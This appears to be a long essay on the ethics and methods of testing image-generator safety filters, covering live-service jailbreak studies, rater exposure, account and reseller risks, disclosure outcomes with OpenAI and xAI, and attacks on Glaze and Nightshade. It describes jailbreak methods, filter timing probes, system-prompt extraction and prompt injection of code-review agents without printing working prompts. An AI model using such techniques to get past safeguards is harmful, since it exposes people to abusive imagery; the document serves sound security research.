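A researcher who sends a vendor a working attack with a harmless payload gives its engineers something to run, and engineers who see a hidden trigger produce a logo can work out what else it could produce. The vendor may still dismiss the demonstration, since a logo on a shirt looks like a curiosity and journalists are unlikely to write about it. Schneier's account of vendors who called flaws "theoretical" seems to support this concern, but those vendors had received announcements without details.

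Managers who decide what to repair first may be harder to convince with a harmless payload. Chen and colleagues sent proof-of-concept examples to two model-sharing sites, and both acknowledged the report without describing a planned repair. The sites may have been unconvinced by the examples, but a simpler explanation is that nobody yet has a reliable way to scan these files. To tell which explanation is right, researchers would have to send vendors pairs of reports that differ only in their payload.

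Harmless pictures can still get a reaction. Reid Southen's images of film characters were not disturbing, but Midjourney banned him after he posted them. The company has never explained why, but copyrighted characters are a legal risk to it. Researchers can choose a harmless payload that matters to the people they need to persuade, such as a competitor's logo in pictures made with a company's own product.

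Researchers can also test the harmful payload privately and publish the success rate, with the pictures masked or left out. Chen and colleagues tested gore and sexual content on their own computers and reported the rates, so site operators who doubt that the logo result carries over can compare the figures. This answers most of the objection where the harmful pictures are legal to make. It can't help with child abuse images, where only testers with legal authority could confirm what the results with glasses suggest.

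### The people who check the pictures

Testing the harmful payload means somebody has to look at the results. Grebe and colleagues had ten people judge 9,000 edited pictures, including 1,000 from the graphic violence cases. Each person judged about 100 of those 1,000 on average, though many of those edits failed and may have shown no injury.

The ten worked for the university as student assistants. The team warned them about the graphic content, asked for their consent, and let them skip any picture or stop at any time without consequences for their jobs. This protection matters because students may find it hard to refuse work from their employer. None of them had helped develop the program, so they were fairer judges of it.

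Chen and colleagues protected the outsiders in their study better than the people who checked the attacks. Participants in an online survey, who compared the quality of poisoned and clean files, saw only safe pictures. But inspectors also had to recheck the gore and sexual images that the automatic judges had rejected. The ethics section covers the artists who make add-on files, the sites that host them and the public, but not the inspectors. The paper appeared at ACM CCS 2026, which follows the USENIX policy that teams should protect their own members from harm.

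Automatic judges can reduce this work but not replace it. In a smaller study by Grebe and colleagues, five people each rated the same 300 edits, and an AI judge agreed with the majority on 87% of them. On one of the two editors in the main study, people accepted more edits than the AI judge did, whichever protection the team used, so relying on the AI judge alone would have made that editor look less dangerous. One compromise is to have people check a random sample, which limits how much they see and still measures how often the AI judge is wrong.

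A proxy such as the glasses avoids most of this exposure and allows a better experiment. Because the pictures were not disturbing, Creţu and colleagues could ask more than a thousand strangers to judge them, and each rater saw only 12. Five members of the team judged the pictures of the three child actors, because the team thought it wrong to send recognisable images of children to outside raters without the children's consent.

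### Masking the published figures

Researchers also have to decide what readers will see. Chen and colleagues masked or blurred the sexual and gory images in their paper and put a warning on the first page. They could print the logo and phishing examples uncensored, so readers can judge at least those for themselves. Grebe and colleagues put a content warning on figures that contain graphic violence. Creţu and colleagues published neither the photographs of the child actors nor any pictures made by the models trained on them.

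A content warning lets readers decide whether to look, but it doesn't protect a real person in the picture. Blurring may not protect them either if the background or their clothing identifies them, which is a good reason to leave such pictures out. If the people are invented, the only concern is the reader, and a warning may be enough.

Masking images makes a paper harder to check, because readers have to trust the researchers that a hidden picture broke the rule, and people often disagree about that. The researchers can partly make up for this by reporting how often independent raters agreed, and by showing reviewers the originals in confidence where that is legal. Masking also does little to prevent misuse, because an abuser who wants to repeat the attack needs the prompts, code or poisoned file, not the figure.

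## Tests of live image services

Researchers can show in a laboratory that an attack beats a filter they chose, but not whether it beats the filters that customers of a hosted service depend on. They can find out by testing the service, but this uses the provider's computers, may take up its staff's time, and puts somebody's account at risk.

### Why a local copy is not enough

In *RISE*, published in September 2026, Kharlapenko and colleagues at the company White Circle measured how poorly local results can carry over. They put an open-weight image model behind a moderation filter with adjustable strictness and trained two programs to write prompts that got nude pictures past a permissive setting. The programs succeeded with 13.0% and 8.3% of their pictures. When the team tightened the filter and changed nothing else, both rates fell to 0%.

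Training against the strict filter from the start didn't help either, because such programs learn from their successes and had almost none. In one comparison, about 1,500 requests at each setting produced 51 successful pictures with the permissive filter and 3 with the strict one.

The team also repeated three published attacks, including SneakyPrompt, on open-weight models like those in the original studies. The attacks succeeded on 92% to 100% of prompts on these models, but human reviewers found no successes on DALL·E 3.

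Researchers can't build a faithful copy of a hosted service from its public parts. Villa and colleagues compared DALL·E 3's decisions with those of a moderation tool that OpenAI offers to outside developers. Of 3,402 prompts, DALL·E 3 rejected 1,652, and the public tool flagged only 344 of those. A team using the tool as a stand-in for DALL·E 3's filters would have missed about four in five rejections.

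Similar evidence comes from outside image tools. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) tested whether outsiders could hijack AI agents that review proposed changes to software on the code-sharing site GitHub. It compared live results with the predictions of three simulators for 69 combinations of attack, model and task. Fourteen combinations worked on the live site. One simulator missed 10 of the 14 and the other two missed all of them. None of the simulators was designed to imitate GitHub, so one that was might do well. But the details they left out, such as where GitHub stores an access key, determined whether the attacks worked.

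### How large a live test should be

Live tests have their own weaknesses. Outsiders can't see which component blocked a request, and if the provider updates a filter halfway through a study, the two halves measure different things. Money and rate limits also restrict the number of requests. Kharlapenko and colleagues ran their largest comparisons, of up to 10,000 calls each, on their own servers because commercial services would have made them impractical. (A call is one request for a picture.)

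The number of prompts a test needs depends on what the researchers want to know. Suppose 3% of prompts get past a filter and each succeeds or fails independently. Then 100 prompts give about a 95% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰), which is enough to show that the flaw exists. Estimating how often the attack works takes more, since even with 500 prompts, researchers could only narrow the rate to between roughly 2% and 5%. Developing a new attack usually takes the most, because all the failed attempts along the way use prompts too. A team that only needs to show a flaw exists therefore can't justify thousands of requests.

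A tester who pays for each picture covers the cost of computing but not of the time staff spend investigating alerts. Other users are unlikely to notice the load on a large service. *RISE* made about 8,000 calls to OpenAI's models in its main nudity tests, a tiny fraction of the billions of images the company's products make each week. The same test could slow down a small company's service, and even if it ran at quiet times, staff would still have to investigate the alerts.

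### What RISE found

*RISE* automates the search for ways to word requests. One language model writes general strategies and turns them into prompts, a second model scores the resulting pictures, and the program keeps revising the strategies that do best. The main test category was female nudity, because all the services forbid it and people agree about it more than about the other categories.

The search stage used 2,500 calls per service. On three services, the team then used another 1,500 calls on the five best strategies. The percentages below are shares of prompts, and each prompt had three chances to produce an explicit picture.

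| Service | Search stage, confirmed by people | Best strategies, automatic judge | Best strategies, confirmed by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 (OpenAI) | 5.2% | 24.4% | 13.3% |
| Nano Banana 2 (Google) | 5.7% | 15.8% | 9.5% |
| GPT-Image-2 (OpenAI) | 1.5% | 5.1% | 3.3% |
| Leonardo.ai | 40.1% | Not run | Not run |

The headline success rate of "up to 13%" excludes Leonardo.ai, where the search stage alone reached 40.1%. The program that achieved the 13% had already learned from earlier attempts on the same service, so an ordinary user typing a few prompts would probably do worse. OpenAI now offers newer image models than the two in the study.

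Kharlapenko and colleagues checked their automatic judge against about 1,300 images they had labelled themselves, and it did better on nudity than most of the judges used in earlier studies. Even so, people confirmed only 55% to 65% of the successes it counted in the second stage. Another weakness is that the labels came from the team that developed the attack and could benefit from a high success rate. Labels from outsiders would have been more convincing, but more people would have had to view the images.

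A single success rate can't describe how safe a service is, because results for nudity were a poor guide to results for other subjects. After correcting for the judge's errors, the team estimated that 47% of prompts for self-harm images succeeded on Nano Banana 2, compared with 11% on GPT-Image-2. On DALL·E 3, people confirmed that 0.9% succeeded. DALL·E 3 was therefore the strongest of the three on self-harm, although it was the weakest on nudity when the program used its best strategies. Part of this difference may come from the method, because a different language model wrote the self-harm prompts for DALL·E 3. People also agree less about what counts as a self-harm image.

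### Earlier attacks under the same judge

In *RISE*, Kharlapenko and colleagues reran an earlier attack, RPG-RT, which had a published success rate of 31% on DALL·E 3. With its usual judge, NudeNet, the attack appeared to succeed on 17 of 33 starting prompts (52%). When they rescored the same pictures with their own judge, they found 3 successes in 990 calls (0.3%).

These percentages exaggerate the fall because one is a share of prompts and the other is a share of calls. The three successful pictures came from at most three of the 33 starting prompts, so RPG-RT succeeded on at most 9% of prompts. The drop from 52% is still large. The success rate of another method, tested on the team's own servers, fell from 73% of prompts to 7%.

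Some of the gap between the published rates and the new ones may have other causes. The team had to rebuild parts of the older methods because the code or prompts were unavailable, and OpenAI may have changed DALL·E 3's filters since the original studies. Rescoring the same pictures avoids both problems, so it is the best evidence that the judge's errors contributed to the gap.

A bad judge also makes the attack less effective. A program that learns from a judge will produce whatever that judge rewards, including harmless pictures misclassified as nudity. When the team trained RPG-RT with the better judge, its success rate on DALL·E 3 rose from 0.3% to 1.7% of pictures. A study that relied on NudeNet would have overstated its attack's success rate and missed a more effective version of the attack.

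### Why an inflated rate weakens the justification

A live test of a filter burdens the provider, exposes the people who check the pictures to upsetting material, and often breaks the provider's terms. Researchers justify this by what they expect to learn. If the judge used to score the attack is wrong about most of the pictures, they learn much less for the same burden. The provider may then investigate harmless pictures, and other teams may run more live tests to match a success rate that nobody achieved.

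Researchers should check their judge on a small set of labelled pictures before sending thousands of requests to somebody else's service. They can do much of this locally. Kharlapenko and colleagues revised their criteria during small pilot runs on their own servers and finalised them before the comparisons they report.

Mustafa, Ye and colleagues (2026) still report much higher success rates in *Low-Effort Jailbreak Attacks Against Text-to-Image Safety Filters*. They tried five kinds of simple, hand-written prompt on the hosted services Gemini, Sora, Grok and Qwen, and report that 49% to 74% of attempts succeeded. The highest figure in the abstract, 74.47%, comes from a local copy of Stable Diffusion and one automatic checker.

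Mustafa and colleagues relied on existing safety checkers and "qualitative inspection", and did not report how often people agreed. They counted "restricted or unsafe content", which is broader than the explicit images that Kharlapenko and colleagues counted. The paper also describes 150 attempts with each kind of prompt but gives one success rate as 63%, which would be 94.5 successful attempts.

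The real rates may still have been well above zero. The two studies tested different services and subjects, and *RISE* also found high rates outside nudity. The hand-written prompts probably produced many borderline pictures, but the study is weak evidence that half of all attempts produce something a provider would clearly forbid. Other researchers could settle much of this by having people who don't know which attack produced each picture rescore them.

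### Testing DALL·E as ordinary customers

Villa and colleagues wanted to learn how DALL·E's filters were arranged, so they needed many different requests rather than a high success rate. They took 42 prompts from earlier studies, translated them into 27 languages, and combined each with three introductory instructions to produce 3,402 prompts.

Researchers sent the same 84 prompts to DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3. DALL·E 2 rejected 8 that DALL·E 3 accepted, and DALL·E 3 rejected 11 that DALL·E 2 accepted, so the newer filters were not simply stricter. Testing one version is therefore a poor guide to which prompts the next will accept.

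The speed of the replies showed roughly where the filters ran. DALL·E 3 returned most rejections within five seconds, before it could have finished a picture. A smaller group of rejections arrived after about 12.5 seconds, which suggests that another filter checked the finished picture. To measure the normal timing of each stage in ChatGPT, the team used 362 harmless image descriptions from a public collection, which worked as well as harmful ones for this part of the study.

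The team also found that DALL·E 3's rewriting step often made prompts milder. In the 33 English prompts the service accepted, rewriting lowered a measure of harmful language by a median of 84%. Counting every accepted prompt as a successful attack would therefore overstate the danger.

DALL·E 3 also accepted more of the prompts in some languages with little online text than in English, a weakness that an English-only test would have missed. For one of these languages, an automatic classifier labelled more than 2.3 times as many images harmful as it did for English. The exact ratio is uncertain because there were only 126 prompts per language and the classifier may have made mistakes.

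Villa and colleagues argue that they did not harm the service because they used it as a regular customer within its rate limits. This argument addresses the concern about load well but is weaker on other concerns, since regular customers don't try to make a service reveal its hidden instructions, and a limit on usage doesn't determine what customers may test. The team limited harm to people by automating what it could and letting only the authors see the prompts and pictures.

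The method of recording replies can change what a service does. When the team first routed its traffic through a recording program, OpenAI's systems identified the connection as a bot and stopped sending the live updates the team wanted to measure. The team then switched to passively recording its own network traffic.

### Testing only accounts you own

Isbarov and colleagues give a clear example of how to limit harm to other customers. They created temporary software projects on GitHub, attacked them from accounts they controlled, and deleted the projects afterwards. They paid the bills and used their own access keys, so any password-like key that an attack stole belonged to the team. Someone studying pictures with hidden instructions could do the same by making the picture on one account and uploading it to an image editor from another, if the provider allows two accounts.

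A test can be unrealistic even when the researchers own both accounts. One attack worked in all five runs from the project owner's account but never started from an outsider's account, because GitHub doesn't show outsiders some of the information the attack requires. The team dropped the attack from its results. The attacking account should therefore have only the privileges that a real attacker would have.

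The rule also doesn't remove the burden on the provider, because the tests run on its computers no matter who owns the accounts. Isbarov and colleagues kept this burden small when they studied an attack that runs up a victim's AI bill. They measured a cost per attack of $0.32 when the model refused and $1.11 when it complied. Instead of running 100 attacks, they used these figures to calculate that 100 would cost $32 to $111.

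The researchers refused to run one test. They suspected that an outsider could get the AI provider to suspend a project's key by repeatedly sending forbidden material to the project's AI reviewer, but some of the material needed for the test is illegal to create. Their work therefore doesn't establish how many violations would lead to a suspension. The suspected attack still shows why testing through someone else's account is risky, since the provider holds the account's owner responsible no matter who wrote the prompt.

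### Borrowed and bought accounts

Researchers may want another account because the service doesn't cover their country, or because they want to test whether it treats teenagers or paying customers differently. The risks depend on how they get access.

| Account | Who risks suspension and cost | Whose data may be exposed | Who can consent | Effect on the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tester's own | The tester, and colleagues if they share it | The tester's | The tester | Valid for that plan and those settings |
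| Another person's, without their knowledge | The owner | The owner's | The owner, but nobody has asked | Past use and settings may affect them |
| Borrowed | The lender | The lender's | The lender, but not for the provider | The tester can at least record the settings |
| Bought | The buyer, and the original owner if a thief sold it | Either person's | Often impossible to tell | The account's history is unknown |
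| Through a reseller | The reseller and perhaps its other customers | The tester's, and perhaps other customers' | The other customers have no say | The reseller may supply a different model |

Using another person's account without their knowledge is the easiest case to reject. The owner could lose their saved pictures, pay for the requests, or face questions about images they never asked for. A researcher who finds a stranger's leaked access key should report it rather than test with it.

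Borrowing an account is better only if the lender understands these risks. A friend who is asked only to lend a login "for some research" hasn't been told that the researcher plans to request hundreds of nude pictures, or that the provider might close the account. Even a willing lender can't waive the provider's rules, which often forbid sharing accounts, or consent for other people whose photographs are stored in the account. If a study needs several kinds of user, its participants could open accounts just for the study and run the tests themselves, and the research team could pay for them.

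Using a bought account is worse because the buyer can't easily check where it came from. If a thief sold it, the purchase rewards the theft and the tests put the victim at further risk. Probably no research question about an image filter would justify this.

If a university department shares one account, a suspension over the tests could also stop colleagues' unrelated work. A separate account for the project avoids this, provided the researchers don't use it to get round an earlier ban.

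The account also affects what the test measures. GPT-Image-2 has a default moderation setting and a much more permissive one, and Kharlapenko and colleagues used the default for their main results. Villa and colleagues found signs that DALL·E 3 followed slightly different instructions in ChatGPT and in its API, the interface other software uses to send it requests. For instance, only the API's instructions mentioned showing a diverse range of people. The team got these instructions by having the language model repeat them, so they may be incomplete. Researchers should still report the interface, plan, settings and date, or readers won't know which filter was tested.

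### Access through resellers

Resellers buy access to AI models and sell it on, often more cheaply or in countries where the provider doesn't operate. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found 17 unofficial resellers in the code of 187 research papers. They tested eight language models that three of these resellers all claimed to offer. In 11 of the 24 combinations of reseller and model, the answers did not match those expected from the advertised model. The identification method is imperfect, but in a controlled trial it wrongly flagged an honest seller only 3% of the time.

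Testing through the resellers could make a model look safer or less safe than it was. One attack on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 for harmfulness on the official service, on a scale from 0 to 1, but about 0.67 through the resellers. An attack on GPT-5-mini scored 0.01 on the official service and 0.05 through one reseller. Researchers who test jailbreaks through a reseller could therefore blame a provider for a flaw in some other model, or miss a real flaw in the provider's own model.

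Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What the Middleman Delivers*, found similar problems among resellers of newer language models. Of 20 resellers offering GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5, 9 gave answers that differed noticeably from the official ones. These included 7 of the 10 that charged less than the official price and 2 of the other 10. After 11 to 18 days, the team retested 35 combinations of reseller and model. The verdict had changed for 7 of them, so a single check before a study is not enough.

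Neither study tested image tools, but the same problem could easily arise with them. A reseller of GPT-Image-2 could choose the permissive moderation setting without telling anyone, and a researcher using that service would report a weaker filter than OpenAI's customers normally get.

Resellers can also read and change everything that passes through them, including uploaded photographs. Wu and colleagues did not measure whether resellers keep this material. For identical requests, five resellers reported thousands more units of input text than the official service did, and account balances showed that at least one charged for the difference.

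Testing through a reseller may also disrupt service for its other customers. *KeyPooling* (2026), an audit of reseller software, found that none of five programs chose an access key based on which customer sent the request, so customers can end up sharing keys. If a provider suspends a key because of a researcher's prompts, other customers using that key may lose access.

Zhang and colleagues recommend using official access wherever possible. Where it isn't, they recommend that researchers name the reseller and keep checking it throughout the study. They also suggest that researchers in countries without access work with colleagues elsewhere who can run the official tests. This is much better than using a reseller when testing an image filter, because the results are meant to describe a particular company's safeguards.

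### Why Midjourney is missing

Kharlapenko and colleagues left out Midjourney because it has no public API suitable for a controlled test. Midjourney also bans automated tools, which rules out scripting the requests another way.

The public knows most about the services that are easiest to test. Leonardo.ai has an API, and a study has published a high failure rate for it. The same study has no figure for Midjourney, which the team didn't test, and this could make Midjourney look safer. Readers can't estimate its rate from the other services, because their rates in the search stage ranged from 1.5% to 40.1%. If customers read a missing result as a good one, companies have a reason to make testing difficult.

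Small tests by hand could still be useful, because typing 100 prompts takes a few hours and would probably reveal a flaw that affects 3% of prompts. Getting permission is harder. Midjourney could solve this by authorising an outside team to run a fixed set of prompts, as long as the team's account had the same filters as everyone else's.

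## What happened after researchers reported flaws

Coordinated disclosure depends on companies fixing the flaws reported to them. For image tools, some of the best public evidence on whether they do comes from Mindgard, a British company that tests AI systems for weaknesses. In the first half of 2026, it reported two problems with ChatGPT's images and one with Grok's, and later checked whether its attacks still worked.

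### The February finding

On 1 January 2026 Mindgard found a way to make ChatGPT produce sexualised pictures of invented and real people. It told OpenAI on 28 January and published the finding on 19 February, according to Mindgard's *OpenAI ChatGPT Content Safety Explicit Image Bypass* (2026). OpenAI therefore had 22 days' notice before publication, compared with the customary 90. Mindgard took almost four weeks to report the flaw, a delay that USENIX would expect an academic team to justify.

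OpenAI replied that it had fixed the problem, but Mindgard soon bypassed the fix. Accounts differ on how much Mindgard had to change its method. Malwarebytes' *ChatGPT produced graphic violent images that shocked researchers* (2026) describes a tweak to the same prompt. A BBC article, republished as Capital FM's *ChatGPT can be made to generate sexualised and violent images, researchers find*, refers to an alternative approach, which the researchers used to make a new picture they showed the BBC.

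If Mindgard only had to tweak its attack to get past OpenAI's fix, OpenAI had probably blocked little more than the wording it received. If Mindgard needed a different approach, OpenAI may have properly fixed the first flaw but left another, which software vendors would count as one repaired bug and one new bug. Both cases are equally bad for the people whose faces appear in the pictures.

### The May report

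In early May, Mindgard examined a prompt that people were sharing online because it made ChatGPT draw odd, unsettling pictures. According to Mindgard's *ChatGPT Produces Snuff, Grok Produces Penthouse*, changing a word or two was enough to get pictures of torture, sexual violence and dead bodies, though the prompt did not ask for any of these. Jim Nightingale, the researcher who found the problem, told the BBC that the pictures had left him "shaken, and in tears".

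Mindgard sent its findings to OpenAI that month and received only an automated reply. The researchers believe OpenAI then tried to block the prompt, but they easily bypassed the block.

OpenAI did more after the BBC contacted it for an article that appeared on 18 June. It said it had investigated and "introduced additional safeguards against this type of prompt". The researchers made further small changes and still got disturbing pictures. On 14 July Mindgard wrote that it was still waiting for a satisfactory fix, and guessed that OpenAI had only added a simple filter. Outsiders can't check that guess, because a more thorough repair that missed a few variants would look the same.

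According to Analytics Insight, the company, apparently OpenAI, was also working on making ChatGPT ask the user for missing material instead of making up a picture. This would change the behaviour that the prompt exploits, so it would be closer to an ordinary software repair than a filter, which has to recognise each new wording.

The September system card for ChatGPT Images 2.5 mentions "added safeguards" on top of the previous version's protections. OpenAI says it added them to address new risks from more capable models, so they are not evidence that Mindgard's reports led to a lasting fix.

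### What the BBC's call changed

These events partly support Schneier's argument that publicity forces companies to fix flaws. OpenAI sent an automated reply to the private report, then issued a statement and added safeguards after the BBC contacted it. It may already have been working on the safeguards, since it had received the report between 18 and 48 days before the article appeared. But the BBC reported that OpenAI took more action after being contacted.

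The BBC called OpenAI before publishing and did not print the prompt. The prospect of bad publicity therefore put pressure on OpenAI without full disclosure. The article could leave out the details because Mindgard had already given them to OpenAI. A detailed private report, followed by a public account without the details, may be enough to get a company's attention.

Keeping the flaw secret for long would also have protected few people, because thousands of users may have been experimenting with the viral prompt, and any of them could have changed the same word or two by accident. If others are likely to find a flaw within days, the company needs to act quickly, and researchers have less reason to give it the full 90 days.

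Heavy publicity does not guarantee that a flaw will be fixed. Earlier in 2026, regulators around the world criticised Grok for making sexualised pictures of real people, and the social network X announced new limits. Nine Reuters reporters then tested Grok with controlled prompts. Malwarebytes reports that 45 of 55 prompts produced sexualised pictures, and that in 31 of those cases the reporters had said the person was vulnerable or would be humiliated. Five days later, 29 of 43 prompts still produced such pictures.

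The success rate fell from 82% to 67%, but with so few prompts the difference could easily be due to chance. Grok's maker had added new limits in response to the publicity, but they didn't stop most of the reporters' requests.

### The same approach on Grok

Mindgard found on 11 June that its ChatGPT prompt also worked on Grok. It emailed xAI's safety address the next day, received an automated reply within hours, and published its account on 14 July, 32 days after the report. Mindgard's timeline lists no further reply from xAI.

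Axios reported in *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* that it also asked the company for comment and got no response. Mindgard gave Axios a video of the prompt still working the weekend before, but when Axios tried the prompt, Grok repeatedly refused to make a picture. Mindgard explained this by saying that repeated attempts can eventually succeed.

Both results could be accurate. If an attack works on 10% of attempts, a reporter who tries it ten times has about a 35% chance of seeing only refusals (0.9¹⁰). The refusals could also have come from a partial fix that xAI made without telling anyone. Mindgard could have helped settle this by publishing how many attempts it made in June and in July, and how many succeeded.

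It is also less clear that xAI regarded the pictures as a flaw. In its terms for Grok, xAI warns users that suggestive prompts may lead to sexual or violent output. OpenAI's published guidelines for ChatGPT prohibit erotica and extreme gore except in contexts such as news or art. A picture can therefore break OpenAI's rules and still be the kind of output xAI has warned users about, although neither company would defend a fake nude of a real person.

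Mindgard describes Grok's pictures as stylised, like a horror film or a men's magazine, and ChatGPT's as closer to leaked police photographs. Peter Garraghan, Mindgard's founder, thinks the difference may come from the training data. The comparison is an impression based on pictures the team chose, without a count. Still, it suggests that researchers who report the same prompt to two companies should describe each company's results separately, because one may have a more serious problem than the other.

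Garraghan told Axios that more testing would probably turn up "worse stuff that will trigger police at your door". Independent testers have to stop before that point, so they can't tell the company how serious the flaw is. The company has to investigate the rest itself, and testers who receive an automated reply have no reason to think it will.

Mindgard says the prompt also works on a variety of other models, but its post names only Grok. Unless Mindgard contacted the makers of the other models privately, they would have learned about the weakness from the news. USENIX suggests using a coordinator in cases like this, where a flaw affects more than one company.

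Mindgard sells testing, and its post about Grok recommends independent testing to readers. This commercial interest is a reason to want outside confirmation of its claims, and some of them have it. The BBC saw how the prompt worked on ChatGPT and viewed some of the pictures. Axios reviewed the prompt but could not reproduce the result on Grok.

### When a repair counts as a failure

Mindgard judged each repair by whether it could still get a forbidden picture. This is a strict test, because a repair fails if even one attempt succeeds, however many are made. Suppose a prompt works 60 times in 100 before a repair, and its best variant works twice in 100 afterwards (invented numbers). The repair would fail the test, but most people who try the prompt out of curiosity would now give up. A determined abuser would need about 35 attempts for an even chance of success, which might take an hour.

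The public record shows that OpenAI's repairs were incomplete, but it contains little evidence of how much they reduced misuse. A better retest would run the original prompt and a fixed set of variants the same number of times before and after the repair, and have the same judge score the results. It would also include some harmless prompts, because a company can block an attack by refusing far more requests.

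| Case | Reported | Made public | Company's response | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, sexualised pictures of real people | 28 January 2026 | 19 February 2026 | OpenAI said it had fixed the flaw | Mindgard got round the fix |
| ChatGPT, violent and sexual pictures | May 2026 | 18 June 2026 | Automated reply, then more safeguards after the BBC's call | Small changes still worked |
| Grok, same approach | 12 June 2026 | 14 July 2026 | Automated reply | Worked for Mindgard, failed for Axios |

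### Acknowledgements without a known repair

OpenAI reportedly acknowledged Villa and colleagues' report on DALL·E's filters within three days in October 2024. The paper appeared at USENIX Security about ten months later, in August 2025, which gave OpenAI far more time than any customary disclosure deadline.

Villa and colleagues listed prompts that worked and also proposed six countermeasures, covering both the jailbreaks and the timing differences that had revealed where the filters ran. They argued that secrecy about safeguards makes it harder for outsiders to give companies useful advice. An acknowledgement of a report only confirms that somebody read it. Kharlapenko and colleagues still got explicit pictures from DALL·E 3 in their 2026 study, but they used a different attack, so their result doesn't show whether OpenAI fixed the weaknesses that Villa and colleagues reported.

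Civitai and Liblib, the two model-sharing sites that received the report on poisoned add-on files, also acknowledged it without describing a planned repair. They could easily delete the files the researchers had uploaded, but finding other people's poisoned files is much harder. According to Chen and colleagues, the sites check preview pictures and look for copies of popular files, but they have no tools for finding hidden functions in a file's numbers.

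Inspecting the files by hand is not realistic. Chen and colleagues cite a case study by Runpod, a company that rents out computing power, which found that people trained 868,069 add-on files a month on Civitai, or about 29,000 a day. Inspectors could not keep up even if users published only a small fraction of these. Users also merge files and upload the result as something new. In the experiments, the hidden behaviour survived more than five rounds of merging, so deleting the original file would leave the merged versions in circulation.

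A 90-day deadline therefore works differently for these sites than for OpenAI. Publication can't force them to install a reliable scanner, because nobody has built one. It could still encourage other researchers to work on one, and users can learn from it that a popular file with attractive previews may be unsafe.

### Mozilla's 0DIN programme

Researchers can also report a flaw through an intermediary. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, founded the 0Day Investigative Network (0DIN) in 2024 to reward people who find weaknesses in generative AI. Testers may be paid through it for image jailbreaks, which OpenAI's own bounty generally excludes.

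0DIN's entry *OpenAI DALL-E3 Guardrail Jailbreak via "Artistic Escalation" Tactic* describes a way to get sexual pictures from DALL·E 3. It lists the disclosure date as 13 March 2025 and the publication date as 20 August 2025, 160 days later. The entry credits an anonymous researcher and does not record whether OpenAI fixed the flaw.

The entry also shows how hard it is to judge severity. Its summary refers to "sexually explicit imagery", but its nudity rating is the lowest level, which covers stylised or abstract figures such as cartoons. It lists the flaw's severity as low and its risk to society as minimal. An engineer might treat the report as urgent after reading only the summary, or leave it for months after reading the ratings.

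Public entries like this one would be more useful if they also listed the date of the company's reply and the result of a retest. Software vulnerability records often list the version that contains the fix. Hosted image services can change without a new version number, so their entries would need a dated retest to show whether the flaw was fixed.

### Reactions to RISE

Kharlapenko and colleagues tested services from several companies and state in *RISE* that they "coordinate with affected vendors before publication". That phrase doesn't specify when the researchers contacted OpenAI and Google, what the companies replied, or whether either changed a filter. It could describe either an ignored email or a month of joint testing, so readers can't use it to judge whether disclosure worked.

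A few weeks later, on 15 October, the Swiss news site Watson covered the study in an article by Kern (2026) headlined *Forscher knacken Nacktbild-Sperren von OpenAI und Google* ("Researchers crack OpenAI's and Google's nude-image blocks"). The introduction says that newer AI models are reportedly even more vulnerable when it comes to forbidden nude pictures.

In the paper's main nudity results, the attack succeeded much less often on OpenAI's newer GPT-Image-2 than on DALL·E 3. The idea that the newer model is more vulnerable may come from the self-harm results, where it did worse.

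Schneier's argument for publicity assumes that bad press goes to the products that deserve it. If a newspaper reports that a company's safeguards have got worse when they have improved, the company learns that better filters won't lead to better coverage. Researchers can reduce this risk by putting the comparison between old and new models in the abstract, where a journalist in a hurry will see it.

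### Glaze and Nightshade

In all these cases, the researchers warned a company that could make changes on its own servers. When researchers break a tool that protects artists' pictures, they usually warn another research team, which has no control over the pictures people have already protected with it.

A University of Chicago team led by the computer scientist Ben Zhao developed Glaze and Nightshade. Glaze, released in 2023, is meant to stop people from training a model to imitate a particular artist. It makes small changes to a picture that people barely notice but that cause an AI model to detect a different style. For example, a charcoal portrait might register as an abstract painting, and a model trained on several such portraits would then learn the wrong style.

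Nightshade, released in 2024, is meant to damage models whose makers use pictures without permission. It can change a picture of a dog, for example, so that a model trained on it learns features of a cat. If enough of these pictures enter the training data, the model starts drawing cats when users ask for dogs. Chen and colleagues list Nightshade among poisoning attacks on image models, which is how a company that trains such models would see it.

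To succeed, Glaze has to protect one artist's pictures from someone who specifically wants them, while Nightshade needs a company to collect many altered pictures without noticing the alterations.

### LightShed and ordinary image models

In *LightShed*, Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) attacked both programs. Their system first detects whether a picture is protected, then estimates the pattern that the program added and removes it. Both programs are freely available, so the team could run them on ordinary pictures to make as many examples as it wanted for learning these patterns. LightShed detected Nightshade pictures with 99.98% accuracy.

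Detection alone defeats Nightshade's main purpose, because a company can leave the altered pictures out of its training data. That would satisfy an artist who only wanted to keep their work out of the model, but not one who hoped to make unauthorised collection expensive, especially if the company cleaned the pictures and trained on them after all. For Glaze, removing the protection matters more than detecting it, because identifying protected work doesn't help someone who wants to copy a particular artist.

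LightShed takes some expertise to build. *Off-the-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need...* (Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues, February 2026) describes a much easier attack. The researchers gave protected pictures to ordinary models that edit images from a written instruction, and the models removed the protective patterns as though they were unwanted noise. In eight case studies covering six protection schemes, including protections against style imitation and deepfakes, this method did better than earlier attacks designed for the purpose.

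The February study also weakens the case for secrecy. If a common image editor and a plain instruction are enough to remove the protection, many abusers who could never have built LightShed could discover the method by accident, and withholding LightShed's code would do little to stop them. The makers of Glaze and Nightshade also can't wait for attackers to lose interest, because companies will keep improving image editors for reasons unrelated to art theft.

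### The argument with the Glaze team

In 2024, Hönig, Rando and colleagues published *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*. They used simple, widely available techniques to weaken Glaze and similar programs, and people who compared the resulting imitations found that the protections no longer worked reliably. The researchers told the programs' makers before publishing, and the Glaze team then released Glaze 2.1, designed to resist one of the techniques.

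The Glaze team argues against writing off such tools mainly because a protection can be useful without being perfect. The project's website warns that Glaze is not a permanent solution and that a future method could expose pictures artists have already protected. The team presents Nightshade as a way to raise the cost of training on unlicensed pictures until paying for them becomes attractive. On this view, a successful laboratory attack doesn't make the program worthless, since companies that collect billions of pictures may not bother to clean each one.

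Hönig and colleagues reply that a weak protection may be worse than none, because an artist who trusts it may post work they would otherwise have kept offline and so become easier to imitate. The researchers want artists to turn to remedies other than software.

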